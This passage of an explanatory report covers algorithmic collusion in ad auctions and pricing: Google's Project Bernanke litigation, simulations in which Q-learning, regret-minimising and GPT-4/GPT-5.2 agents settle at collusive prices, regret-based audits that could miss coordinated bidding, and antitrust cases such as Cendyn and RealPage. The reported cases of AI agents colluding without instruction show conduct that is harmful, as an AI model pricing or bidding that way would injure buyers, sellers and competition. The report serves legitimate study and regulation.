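Google Ads loses 15 cents on the second slot but covers this with its extra margin on the first. The first publisher loses 23 cents and the second gains 65 cents, so together they gain 42 cents in this example. If a rival exchange could have sold the second slot, the publishers would gain less, and Google would have taken the sale from that exchange.

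At first, Google kept its average share at 14% for each publisher. From August 2015, a version called Global Bernanke let the average differ between publishers, so savings at one website could pay for higher bids at another. The Justice Department alleged that this benefited the publishers Google most feared losing and harmed those unlikely to leave. According to the plaintiffs' expert in Castel's case, Google observed that the program raised the win rate of Google Ads from 34% to 41%.

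In April 2016, Google began charging winning advertisers that used its automated bidding tools only the lowest amount that would have won. One of Google's experts argued that this made truthful bidding optimal for these advertisers. In September 2019, when AdX moved to first-price auctions, Google replaced the scheme with a version called Alchemist. The plaintiffs' expert thought the original method no longer worked, partly because a second bid no longer set the price.

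### What the courts have decided about Bernanke

In December 2025, Castel refused to let one advertiser, who had spent less than $500 over three months, sue on behalf of all Google Ads customers. The advertiser's expert had estimated that Google's Bernanke program raised prices by 4.5% for those who paid per click, and put the damages at $305 million in one model and $233 million in another. Castel objected that these estimates averaged over advertisers whose prices differed widely. They also included purchases outside AdX, where the program did not operate. Citing the plaintiffs' expert, Castel described Google as secretly manipulating bids, but he did not decide whether the program broke the law.

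A federal court in Virginia ruled in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and publishers' ad servers. In October 2025, Judge Castel held that Google could not dispute many of those findings again in the private lawsuits. PPC Land's *Court clears path for private damages in Google ad tech cases* lists the practices his ruling covers. The list includes a separate scheme for adjusting Google's share of revenue, but not Project Bernanke.

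Google has acknowledged that it did not tell publishers how its Bernanke program worked. In a court filing quoted in ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*, it denied having an unfair advantage and described the data it used as "comparable to data maintained by other buying tools". The plaintiffs' expert disagreed, arguing that the program needed information available only through Google's publisher ad server.

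### How close Bernanke comes to representative bidding

| | Representative bidding | Project Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the bids | An agent acting for the coalition | Google Ads, acting for its advertisers |
| Member that can win | The one with the highest value | The one with the highest bid |
| Competing bid from inside the group | Zero | Lowered, so that it no longer sets the publisher's price |
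| Who holds the saving | The winning member | Google Ads |
| What the saving buys | More slots for that member | More slots for Google's advertisers in general |
| Limit on spending | Each member's required return | Google's average share of payments |
| Owner of the exchange | Independent of the agent | The same company |

The two schemes are similar because their spending limits let both use money from cheap slots to win expensive ones. Google Ads could accept a low or negative margin on one slot if it earned a high margin on another, just as an RoS autobidder can accept a loss. But Bernanke's constraint protected Google's margin, so one advertiser could pay for a higher bid made for another.

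Because Google owned both the exchange, AdX, and the buying tool, its motive also differed from an agency's. An agency gains by lowering what its clients pay the seller, whereas Google could gain by bringing more sales to AdX even if some publishers received higher prices. Bernanke shows that a buying tool can suppress its advertisers' competing bids and reuse the savings on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of what an independent agency would do, because an independent agency has no exchange to promote and may not know publishers' reserve prices.

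### The missing evidence on return-on-spend bidders

No field study has measured coordination among return-on-spend (RoS) autobidders. The 2023 test assumes that bidders maximise utility, the merger research lacks data on individual bids, and the iPinYou simulation draws both values and outside bids from a pool of recorded prices. The public figures for Bernanke combine all Google Ads customers, with and without return targets.

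The existing test would also be poor at detecting representative bidding, because it needs a bid from the lower-ranked client. A silenced member bids zero and disappears from the list of winning ads, so in the records it looks like an advertiser that had no interest in the visitor.

Researchers would therefore need to know which campaigns qualified for each auction, including those that did not bid, and the software's estimate of what the slot was worth to each one. They would also need every bid, price and quality score, each campaign's return target and budget, and a record of which system set its bids. With the history of each multiplier, they could compare a member's actual bid with what it would have bid alone, which is (1 + 1/λ) times its value. If a member consistently bid zero when a partner valued the slot more, that would be much stronger evidence of coordination than a low price.

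An agency or platform could measure the effect on prices by turning coordination on and off at random. Switching it auction by auction would give misleading results, because an RoS autobidder would use its savings from coordinated auctions to bid more in the uncoordinated ones used for comparison. The experiment would have to randomise whole groups of campaigns that don't compete with each other, each with its own budget and return constraint, and run long enough for the bid multipliers to settle.

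## Whether learning algorithms collude without being told to

People use the phrase "algorithmic collusion" for two things. In representative bidding, the software lowers prices because its designer meant it to, and Guan and colleagues accordingly describe the coordinator as a central planner. But separate programs can also end up at low bids or high prices, even if each works for a different owner and is told only to do well for that owner. Economists call this tacit collusion, an outcome that favours the participants as an agreement would but is reached without agreement or communication. A common agent can suppress bids from the first auction, whereas separate learners have to discover low bids by trial and error.

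### The pricing experiment that began the debate

Most research on tacit collusion by algorithms is about sellers, who gain from high prices just as bidders gain from low ones. In the best-known study, published in 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated two competing sellers that each used a Q-learning program to set prices. Each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random.

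The sellers' joint profit is highest at the monopoly price and lower at the competitive price, where neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the difference in profit between the two. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adds that the programs had learned something like a system of punishment. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them again, which made the cut unprofitable.

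The learning took around 1.5 million rounds, according to Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. A shop that changed its price every hour would need about 170 years to go through that many. Ad auctions are much faster. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* that the *New York Times* website alone sells more than 25 million ad views a day.

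### Q-learning bidders in ad auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two Q-learning bidders that both value every slot at 1 and can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. These bidders are simpler than Calvano and colleagues' sellers because they keep no record of earlier auctions beyond their current estimates. In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, bidders in second-price auctions ended up bidding the maximum, so the seller earned 0.95 per slot. In first-price auctions, they ended up bidding much less, and the seller earned 0.24 per slot on average.

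Suppose both first-price bidders offer 0.20. Each wins half the slots and earns 0.40 per auction on average. If one of them tries 0.25, it wins every slot and earns 0.75, while its rival earns nothing and starts trying other bids. Once the rival also reaches 0.25, each earns only 0.375. The first bidder's estimate of what 0.25 earns falls, so it returns to 0.20, and eventually the rival does too. The bids cycle at low levels because each program keeps returning to a bid that used to pay better, not because either is punishing the other.

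A second-price auction lacks the downward half of this cycle. A bidder that bids 0.80 against a rival's 0.20 wins and pays 0.20, so it has no reason to lower its bid. In a first-price auction, the same bidder would learn to bid 0.25. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by adding an artificial pull towards lower bids, and second-price bids then fell too. They also started second-price bidders at 0.40 to see whether low bids would last. With enough experimentation, bids rose back to the competitive level.

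In first-price auctions, bids rose to nearly the competitive level when the seller told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, bidders can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once. A bidder whose rival has moved to 0.40 immediately learns that 0.30 would earn nothing and stops returning to it. Google began giving buyers the same information when it switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions.

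The low bids may also depend on the simplicity of the market, in which both bidders always have the same value and neither faces a changing set of rivals. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, the learning algorithms had private values that varied from auction to auction, and they competed both against copies of themselves and against each other. They did not systematically hold their bids down. But those results apply to a stable market, and real ad markets change constantly.

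Lower ad bids can also benefit shoppers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated Q-learning sellers that choose both a product's price and a bid for the sponsored position above the search results. When many shoppers look only at the top results, competition for that position raises sellers' advertising costs and product prices. The algorithms learned to bid less, which cut those costs, and product prices fell below the competitive level. Data from more than 2,000 Amazon search keywords fit this prediction: where shoppers found searching hard, heavier use of algorithms went with lower prices. This is a correlation, and Zhao and Berman estimated algorithm use from how sellers' prices move together.

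### When regret-minimising bidders pay too little

Many bidding programs aim for low regret, which in work on tacit collusion usually means the gap between what a program earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single bid in every auction. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies a standard method called multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards bids that would have earned more in the past.

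The main example is a second-price auction between bidders with values of 1 and 0.5. Truthful bidding would give a price of 0.5, but in the simulation the winner paid only about 0.27 on average. The stronger bidder soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. The weaker bidder then earns nothing whether it bids 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, so it doesn't learn to bid its true value, and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5. In a first-price auction, the same method led to a price of about 0.5.

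This reverses the ranking of the two formats under Q-learning. A seller can't rule out low bids just by choosing a format, because the format's effect depends on how the bidders learn.

The low second-price revenue also gives advertisers a reason to mislead their own software. Suppose an advertiser with a value of 0.4 faces one with a value of 0.5. If both report honestly, the first always loses. If it reports a value of 1, it always wins and pays about 0.27, gaining about 0.13 per auction. The problem is worse in a first-price auction for two slots where the lower slot gets half as many clicks. When two equal advertisers report honestly, the seller collects 31% of the total value, close to the 33% that equilibrium theory predicts. If they choose their reports strategically, the seller's share falls to 11%.

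### Language models as sellers and bidders

Large language models don't need a long training period in the market, since they can follow written instructions from the first round. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and notes it had written to itself, and its instructions never mentioned cooperation. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were higher when the instructions repeated the goal of long-run profit than when they included a reminder that undercutting a rival sells more.

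The agents' notes often warned against price wars. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and reran them with an agent's plans replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. When the researchers repeated the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, prices averaged $1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

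Their auction experiment is closer to advertising. Two GPT-4 agents with the same constant value competed in 300 first-price auctions per run, with 12 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid almost their full value and kept 0.6% of it each. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5% each, leaving the seller with 77% of the value. The seller got only 24% from Q-learning bidders, but the language models were told the lowest winning bid after each auction, the same information that made Q-learning bidders compete. The data are from March 2024, and the newer model was tested only on pricing.

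Later work suggests that language models reach high prices quickly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents told to place a high value on future profit settled at about $1.80 in all 10 runs, after an average of 195 rounds. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that using different models for different sellers does not reliably prevent collusion.

High prices can also come from poor judgement. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot with the model GPT-6-Luna in which three of five markets reached collusive prices within 30 rounds. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level, so both sellers would have earned more by charging less. When a fresh agent replaced one seller, it opened near the highest price it had been told customers would pay, and collusion ended because prices rose.

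Some experiments let the agents talk, which makes any collusion explicit. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies markets where buyers and sellers both post offers, and finds that sellers collude significantly more when they can exchange messages. Regulatory oversight reduces the effect, and pressure to raise profits increases it. In a second pilot with this kind of market, *Sticky Collusion* found that all five sellers asked the same price every hour. This did not mean prices were high, since only one session traded above $92 and the competitive price was $90.

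### Learners that cannot sustain high prices

Nisan and Zerah ask which algorithms are certain not to collude. They first define what makes an action bad in light of past rounds. Action a is δ-dominated by action a′ after t rounds if a would have earned at least as much as a′ in no more than δt of them. With δ = 0.01, for example, a′ would have earned more in at least 99% of those rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that in the long run it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, whatever its opponents do.

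The requirement has a strong effect when every seller meets it. For example, suppose two sellers have no costs and can set prices from 0 to 10. A seller charging p against a rival charging q attracts a share e⁻ᵖ/(e⁻ᵖ + e⁻ᑫ) of the customers. The competitive price is 2.

1. The best reply to a rival charging 10 is about 8.05, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. Every price above 8.05 therefore earns less than 8.05 does, whatever the rival charges, and both sellers learn to avoid it.
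2. Now that neither seller charges more than 8.05, the best reply to the highest remaining price is about 6.37. Prices between 6.37 and 8.05 become dominated in turn.
3. The upper limit continues to fall, to 4.99, 3.92, 3.15 and so on towards 2. Very low prices disappear in the same way from below.

Nisan and Zerah prove that domination-avoiding learners follow this process in any game with finitely many actions. In the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues made standard, with two identical sellers, only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price survive. Multiplicative weights and several other standard methods are domination-avoiding, even when a learner runs a separate copy of the method for each of finitely many situations, such as each combination of last round's prices. Memory alone therefore does not make collusion possible.

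### Why low regret is not enough

Low regret does not guarantee competition, because regret compares a seller's earnings only with what a single fixed price would have earned. In the same example, suppose both sellers charge 10 in about 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the other 1%, always switching together. Each earns about 9.90 per round. A seller that always charged 8 would earn about 7.1, since it would miss the rare large profits. A seller that always charged 993 would earn about 9.8, almost all of it in the rounds when the other seller charges 1,000. No fixed price does better than switching, so neither seller has any regret, even though both always charge at least five times the competitive price.

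A similar pattern works in a first-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which two bidders, who each value the slot at 1, always make the same bid as each other and divide their time equally among bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each earns 0.271 per auction on average, and neither could earn more than 0.27 by switching to a fixed bid. The seller gets an average of 0.46 per slot, compared with about 1 under competition.

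A stricter measure, internal regret, does rule these patterns out. It is the most a seller could have gained by replacing one particular price with another every time it charged the first. A seller that replaced every price of 10 with 8.05 would raise its profit in those rounds from 5 to about 7.05. Nisan and Zerah prove that every algorithm with vanishing internal regret is domination-avoiding.

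The synchronised patterns are also unlikely to arise by accident. In Nisan and Zerah's simulations, multiplicative weights and another common low-regret method settled at the competitive price within a million rounds. Kolumbus and Nisan describe how a designer could produce such a pattern deliberately, by programming each agent to follow a fixed schedule as long as the other does.

### How other learners escape the result

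Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers are not domination-avoiding because they take future profits into account. A price cut earns more now but leads to a round in which the rival also charges less, so the program learns to avoid it. A domination-avoiding learner cannot keep choosing an action that is worse now for the sake of a later gain. Nisan and Zerah consider this restriction the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will look ahead. The language models told to maximise long-run profit were thereby instructed to look ahead.

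Out-of-date estimates can also keep bids low. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had no memory of past bids, so they could not punish rivals for them. Their bids stayed low because they updated their estimated payoff only for the bid they had just placed. Bids were no longer low once the bidders could evaluate every possible bid after each auction.

The theorem also guarantees little in second-price auctions. Multiplicative weights is domination-avoiding, yet it produced the price of 0.27 in Kolumbus and Nisan's example. The weaker bidder's low bids are not dominated, because low bids and truthful bids both earn nothing against a rival that always bids above 0.5.

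### High prices without threats

Economists usually explain collusion by each firm's fear of retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* constructs equilibria for two sellers in which one follows a low-regret strategy and prices still stay high, as Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) describe in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. A regulator that looked only for retaliation would miss such cases.

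These outcomes are harder to maintain with more sellers. Collina and colleagues study a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, the competitive price is 0 and the highest possible price is 1. If N sellers are in a collusive equilibrium and one that earns no more than the median profit switches to a low-regret strategy, the average market price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N, or 0.33 for ten sellers. If M sellers switch, the upper limit is M/e^(M−1), or 0.09 for five. Sellers whose software can recognise who has switched and adapt may still keep the price high after a single switch.

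To study whether firms would choose collusive software, Luo and colleagues trained pricing agents in advance, then let firms choose which agent to use and how quickly it should adapt to an unfamiliar rival. When firms had equal costs, rational choices could lead to collusion with every type of algorithm tested, although the researchers found no credible threats between trained agents. Unequal costs and shorter contests each substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning agents.

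Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that sellers can't reliably profit by ignoring each other's prices. Some researchers had suggested they could, since programs that experiment at the same time may treat a shared price rise as strong demand. If two sellers that ignore each other's prices experiment too little, they can end up almost anywhere between competitive and collusive prices. But a seller that takes its rival's prices into account earns more than one that doesn't, and when all sellers do so, prices become competitive.

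### What this implies for return-on-spend autobidders

Almost all of this research assumes that bidders or sellers maximise profit. A return-on-spend (RoS) autobidder instead bids more as its surplus grows. In simulations by Guan and colleagues, independent RoS autobidders competed away nearly all of their surplus.

If the two bidders in Kolumbus and Nisan's example, who have values of 1 and 0.5, use Feng and colleagues' algorithm instead of multiplicative weights, both start by bidding twice their value. The bidder with the higher value wins with a bid of 2 and pays the other's bid of 1. It breaks even, its rival wins nothing, and neither multiplier changes. The seller therefore collects 1 per slot, compared with 0.5 from truthful bidders and 0.27 from multiplicative weights. With other values the price would differ, but it could never fall below the loser's value, because the algorithm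 never bids less than the bidder's value.

This protection depends on the algorithm and the auction. A return-on-spend bidder with a tight budget may bid below its value, and in a first-price auction every bidder has reason to do so. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* comes closest to covering these cases, since its main results also hold for return-on-spend bidders with a budget.

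Nisan and Zerah's theorem does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that each combination of actions always brings the same reward. For an RoS bidder, a slot that costs more than it is worth can be a good purchase when the bidder has surplus to spare and a bad one a day later if it has used up that surplus, so no bid can be classified as dominated from the auction's payoffs alone.

RoS bidders could gain from tacit collusion. In the earlier market with two members and Beta(4,1) outside bids, coordination raised their total value by about 16%. To coordinate without a common agent, each bidder would have to give up slots it could win now so that the other would do the same later. Feng and colleagues' algorithm cannot learn this because it responds only to its own accumulated surplus. An autobidder trained by reinforcement learning to maximise value over a whole campaign might learn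 it. Zhao and Berman note that companies already use reinforcement learning to set ad bids, but none of these experiments tests such bidders under an RoS constraint.

### Auditing an algorithm from its bids

If some learning algorithms compete and others don't, a regulator could test which kind a firm is using, but would need to look at more than price levels. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) examines three simulated markets with prices above the competitive level. In two, the agents punished rivals who undercut them, and removing the agents' concern for the future weakened the arrangement but did not bring prices down to the competitive level. In the third, there was no sign of collusion, and the high price probably reflected limits on the electricity network that gave some producers market power.

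In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test based on regret. An auditor uses a seller's records to check, for each price the seller charged, whether another price would have earned more in the same rounds. If every seller keeps this stricter form of regret close to zero, the market outcome is competitive. The auditor needs no evidence of intent or communication and doesn't have to read the seller's code.

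The original test required the algorithm to charge every possible price with some probability, so that the auditor could estimate what each would have earned. Hartline and co-authors relax this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) by testing a pessimistic estimate of regret, which lets more efficient algorithms qualify. The auditor still needs a record of the probabilities the algorithm used to choose its prices.

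The test also depends on knowing the seller's costs. In the earlier pricing example, a price of 10 is five times the competitive level if the seller has no costs, but equals the competitive level if each sale costs 8. Hartline and co-authors found in experiments that a regulator with very limited knowledge of costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level. In an ad auction, the corresponding unknown is what the slot is worth to each advertiser.

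Even an auditor that knew every advertiser's value would have trouble using a regret test to detect representative bidding in a second-price auction. A silenced member could outbid the representative only at a loss, so it has no regret from bidding zero. The representative has regret only in auctions where it overbids and wins at a loss, and an independent RoS bidder does the same. The test would therefore pass the member that withheld its bid and flag advertisers that were competing hard.

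Measuring regret in value won within the RoS constraint would help only a little. A coalition member with unspent surplus could have bought more slots, but so could an independent bidder in a market with weak competition. The test would still take the other bids as given and check each bidder separately, even though the coordination consists of one party choosing the bids together.

The same audit would work much better in a first-price auction, where the representative's low bid would often let a silenced member win at a profit. The member's regret would grow with each auction in which the records showed it passing up such a gain.

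## When antitrust law treats coordinated bidding as an illegal agreement

A regret test measures how each bidder behaves, while the first question in antitrust law is whether independent firms made an agreement. If two groups of advertisers place the same bids and pay the same prices, it is therefore possible that only one group has broken the law.

### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

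Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit said a claimant must show that there was an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained competition. The court described an agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

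Courts usually apply the rule of reason to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable. They study the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. But they presume harm for a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including price fixing, and these agreements are called illegal per se. Showing that the prices were fair is not a defense in a per se case.

Bid rigging is illegal per se, and the Justice Department prosecutes it as a crime. The maximum penalties under the Sherman Act are normally a $100 million fine for a company and ten years in prison for an individual. The rule covers buyers at an auction as well as sellers competing for a contract. In *United States v. Joyce* (2018), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a property investor who had agreed with others not to compete at foreclosure auctions in California. The investors paid each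 other for holding back, much like the rings that Graham and Marshall described.

The Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to buyers in *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948). Beet farmers had accused sugar refiners of agreeing on what they would pay for beets. The court let the lawsuit proceed, holding that such an agreement would break the law. A 2012 case resembles representative bidding. The Justice Department sued two gas companies, SG Interests and Gunnison Energy, which had agreed in writing that only SG would bid for certain federal leases and that Gunnison would get a share of what SG won. The companies settled.

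Written proof of an agreement is rare, so claimants usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, because independent firms often respond to a market in the same way. The Third Circuit also looks for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a firm acting alone, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances.

### The European rules on buying together

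Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It also bans concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate to avoid the risks of competing, even if they never settle on a full plan.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors distinguish joint purchasing from buyer cartels. In joint purchasing, several buyers negotiate together with a supplier and buy on the terms they obtain. The Commission considers this unlikely to harm competition if the buyers' combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The members of a buyer cartel deal with the supplier separately but coordinate what they pay or how they negotiate. The Commission treats that as a restriction by object, so it doesn't need to prove an effect on prices. In 2020 it fined three companies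 a total of €260 million for coordinating to lower the price they paid for ethylene, a chemical used in plastics.

The guidelines give two signs of genuine joint purchasing: the supplier knows it is negotiating with a group, and a written agreement sets out how the group works, so that an authority can check it later. An advertising coalition would have difficulty showing the first. A search engine may know that one agency manages several accounts, but it receives separate bids in the names of separate advertisers and has no reason to think that one is low for another's benefit. An agency would find it even harder to present the disguised bids in Decarolis and colleagues' model as open negotiation, because it chooses them to look competitive.

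### One advertiser with many campaigns

The Third Circuit describes the goal of antitrust law as preserving "independent centers of decision-making", a phrase from *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984). In that case the Supreme Court held that a company cannot conspire with its own wholly owned subsidiary. A retailer that instructs the algorithms for its own ads to coordinate, which is one of the two situations in Guan and colleagues' model, therefore has nobody to make an agreement with. EU law reaches the same result by treating a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking.

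A claimant would have to prove that the campaigns belong to more than one independent business. Suppose a pizza chain runs ads for its own restaurants and its franchisees' restaurants, all bidding on the same searches. The ads carry one brand, but each franchisee may keep its own profits and make its own decisions. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the league's teams remained separate decision-makers when they licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned company. Lower courts have not settled how large a stake one company must hold in another before the two count as a single business.

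A single advertiser could in theory violate the separate ban on monopolisation by using its power as a buyer, but it would need a dominant share of ad purchases in some market. That would be hard to show for one retailer on a large search engine.

### Rivals who agree to share a bidding agent

Competing advertisers can legally hire the same agency. A claimant would have to prove that the clients agreed to let the agency hold back some of their bids for each other's benefit. If the agency's sales pitch promised rivals that they would no longer bid against each other, and all of them then signed contracts, that would be strong evidence. Payments from clients that win slots to those that stay out would also be strong evidence. Romano and colleagues study such payments as a way to keep clients in a coalition.

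A coalition whose members don't pay each other could still produce incriminating records. The hybrid algorithm from *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* calculates what each client would have bid alone, so anyone who obtained its records could compare those bids with the bids actually placed.

Using software to coordinate bids would not change the analysis. The Third Circuit quotes a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): if a person could not lawfully collect confidential pricing plans from every competitor and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. The equivalent in an ad auction would be collecting clients' valuations and telling most of them to bid nothing.

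The clients' best defence would be that the coordination is part of a useful joint service. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative of office-supply shops as automatically suspect, because such groups can save money on ordering and storage. An agency can also save its clients money, for example by better predicting which visitors will buy. But it could make those predictions and still enter a competitive bid for every client. An agreement to withhold bids therefore looks much more like bid rigging than a necessary part of running an agency.

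The closest US decision involved advertisers who agreed directly with each other. The online retailer 1-800 Contacts and 14 rivals agreed, mostly to settle trademark disputes, not to bid on each other's brand names in search auctions. The FTC argued that the agreements harmed shoppers and reduced search engines' revenue. A federal appeals court in New York overturned the FTC's decision in 2021, holding that agreements protecting trademarks should be judged under the full rule of reason and that the FTC had not proved its case under that standard. Representative bidding would be harder to defend because it also covers ordinary keywords, such as "running shoes", in which no member has a trademark to protect.

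The European Commission has also treated limits on search bidding as a competition problem. In 2018 it fined the clothing company Guess almost €40 million, partly for stopping its authorised retailers from bidding on the Guess name. However, Guess imposed that restriction on its own retailers as their supplier, and neither decision settles how a court would classify an agency that coordinates rivals' bids.

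### Rivals who unknowingly use the same agent

Clients may each hire the agency for their own reasons and never discuss bidding with one another. Lawyers compare this kind of case to a wheel, in which the agency is the hub, its clients are the spokes, and an agreement among the clients would be the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between the agency and each client, and a per se case fails.

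Two appeals courts have examined this problem in lawsuits over the same pricing software, which Cendyn sells to hotels. Both cases were at an early stage, so the courts had to assume that the hotel guests' factual allegations were true.

| | *Gibson* | *Cornish-Adebiyi* |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
| Decision | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
| Agreements the court examined | Each hotel's own software licence | An alleged agreement among the hotels |
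| Rivals' confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn pooled it | Alleged pooling in real time |
| Result | Dismissed | Claim may proceed |

Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that competing hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the software's prices. But the guests had dropped that claim on appeal, and argued only that many separate licences, followed by higher prices, must together restrain trade. The court disagreed because nothing in the licences limited any hotel's ability to compete. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

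In the Atlantic City case, the guests alleged that each hotel gave the software its current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knew that its competitors were doing the same, and received recommendations based on all the hotels' data. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of these recommendations. The hotels argued that they could always override the software, but the Third Circuit replied that firms can fix prices even if they sometimes depart from them. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, but this did not change the court's view because the alleged conspiracy lay in how they later used it together.

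The court gave particular weight to the hotels keeping room prices up while rooms stood empty. Casino hotels have an unusual reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble. From 2017 to 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The judges could think of no explanation except collusion, but figures in their own footnotes suggest that the hotels may have had independent reasons to charge more for rooms. Between the 2017 and 2019 reports, gambling fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue to 55%, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%. The guests suing the hotels will need stronger evidence later in the case.

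Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, say the Third Circuit's ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. The two appeals courts reached opposite results, but they ruled on different claims, so the conflict between them is narrower than it appears. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) describes the Third Circuit's decision as the first appellate decision to squarely address what a hub-and-spoke complaint about an algorithm must contain. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that such a claim can survive if competitors allegedly pooled sensitive data through the software, but fails otherwise.

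### What the RealPage settlement would forbid a bidding agency to do

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, and the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two theories of illegal agreement. Landlords allegedly agreed to share sensitive data through the software, and also to use a product they knew would align their rents. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

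The settlement bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using competing landlords' non-public data when its software recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. Landlords must also remain free to reject a recommendation.

An agency under the same terms could still use old campaigns to learn which visitors tend to buy. It could not use representative bidding, because choosing the member with the highest value requires comparing rivals' current private valuations in every auction. But the terms bind only RealPage, and the Department of Justice notes that the right limits on data depend on the industry.

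The government's second theory could apply more broadly. In a July 2026 filing on the landlord Willow Bridge, the Department of Justice said landlords had agreed with RealPage to align prices when they licensed its software, understanding the likely effect. If a court accepted the same reasoning for advertising, an advertiser that knew its agency suppressed rivals' bids might be liable even if it never contacted those rivals. Willow Bridge also settled, so that case won't test the theory.

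Private cases have also ended in settlements. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved class settlements in October 2026. The District of Columbia's suit continues, but the judge has cancelled the trial planned for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### How the hub-and-spoke cases apply to bids

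A claimant challenging an autobidder has some advantages that the hotel guests lacked. Hotels could reject a recommended price, but an autobidder places the bid itself, so the client has handed over the decision completely. The coordinator in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* also needs every member's value and budget, confidential information that competitors would not normally share.

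It would be much harder to prove that advertisers knew about the arrangement. The Atlantic City hotels allegedly knew that their competitors used the software and how it worked. An advertiser may know that its agency also serves a rival without knowing that the agency withholds bids. A claimant would need contracts, reports or messages showing that clients understood the arrangement and stayed in it.

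Conduct against self-interest is also hard to apply as a test in a second-price auction. A hotel with empty rooms loses revenue by keeping its prices high, but a bidder whose bid is suppressed often loses nothing, because its partner would have outbid it anyway. However, an independent bidder wouldn't know in advance which auctions it would lose. If a client bid zero only when another client valued the slot more, the pattern would suggest that information had passed between their accounts.

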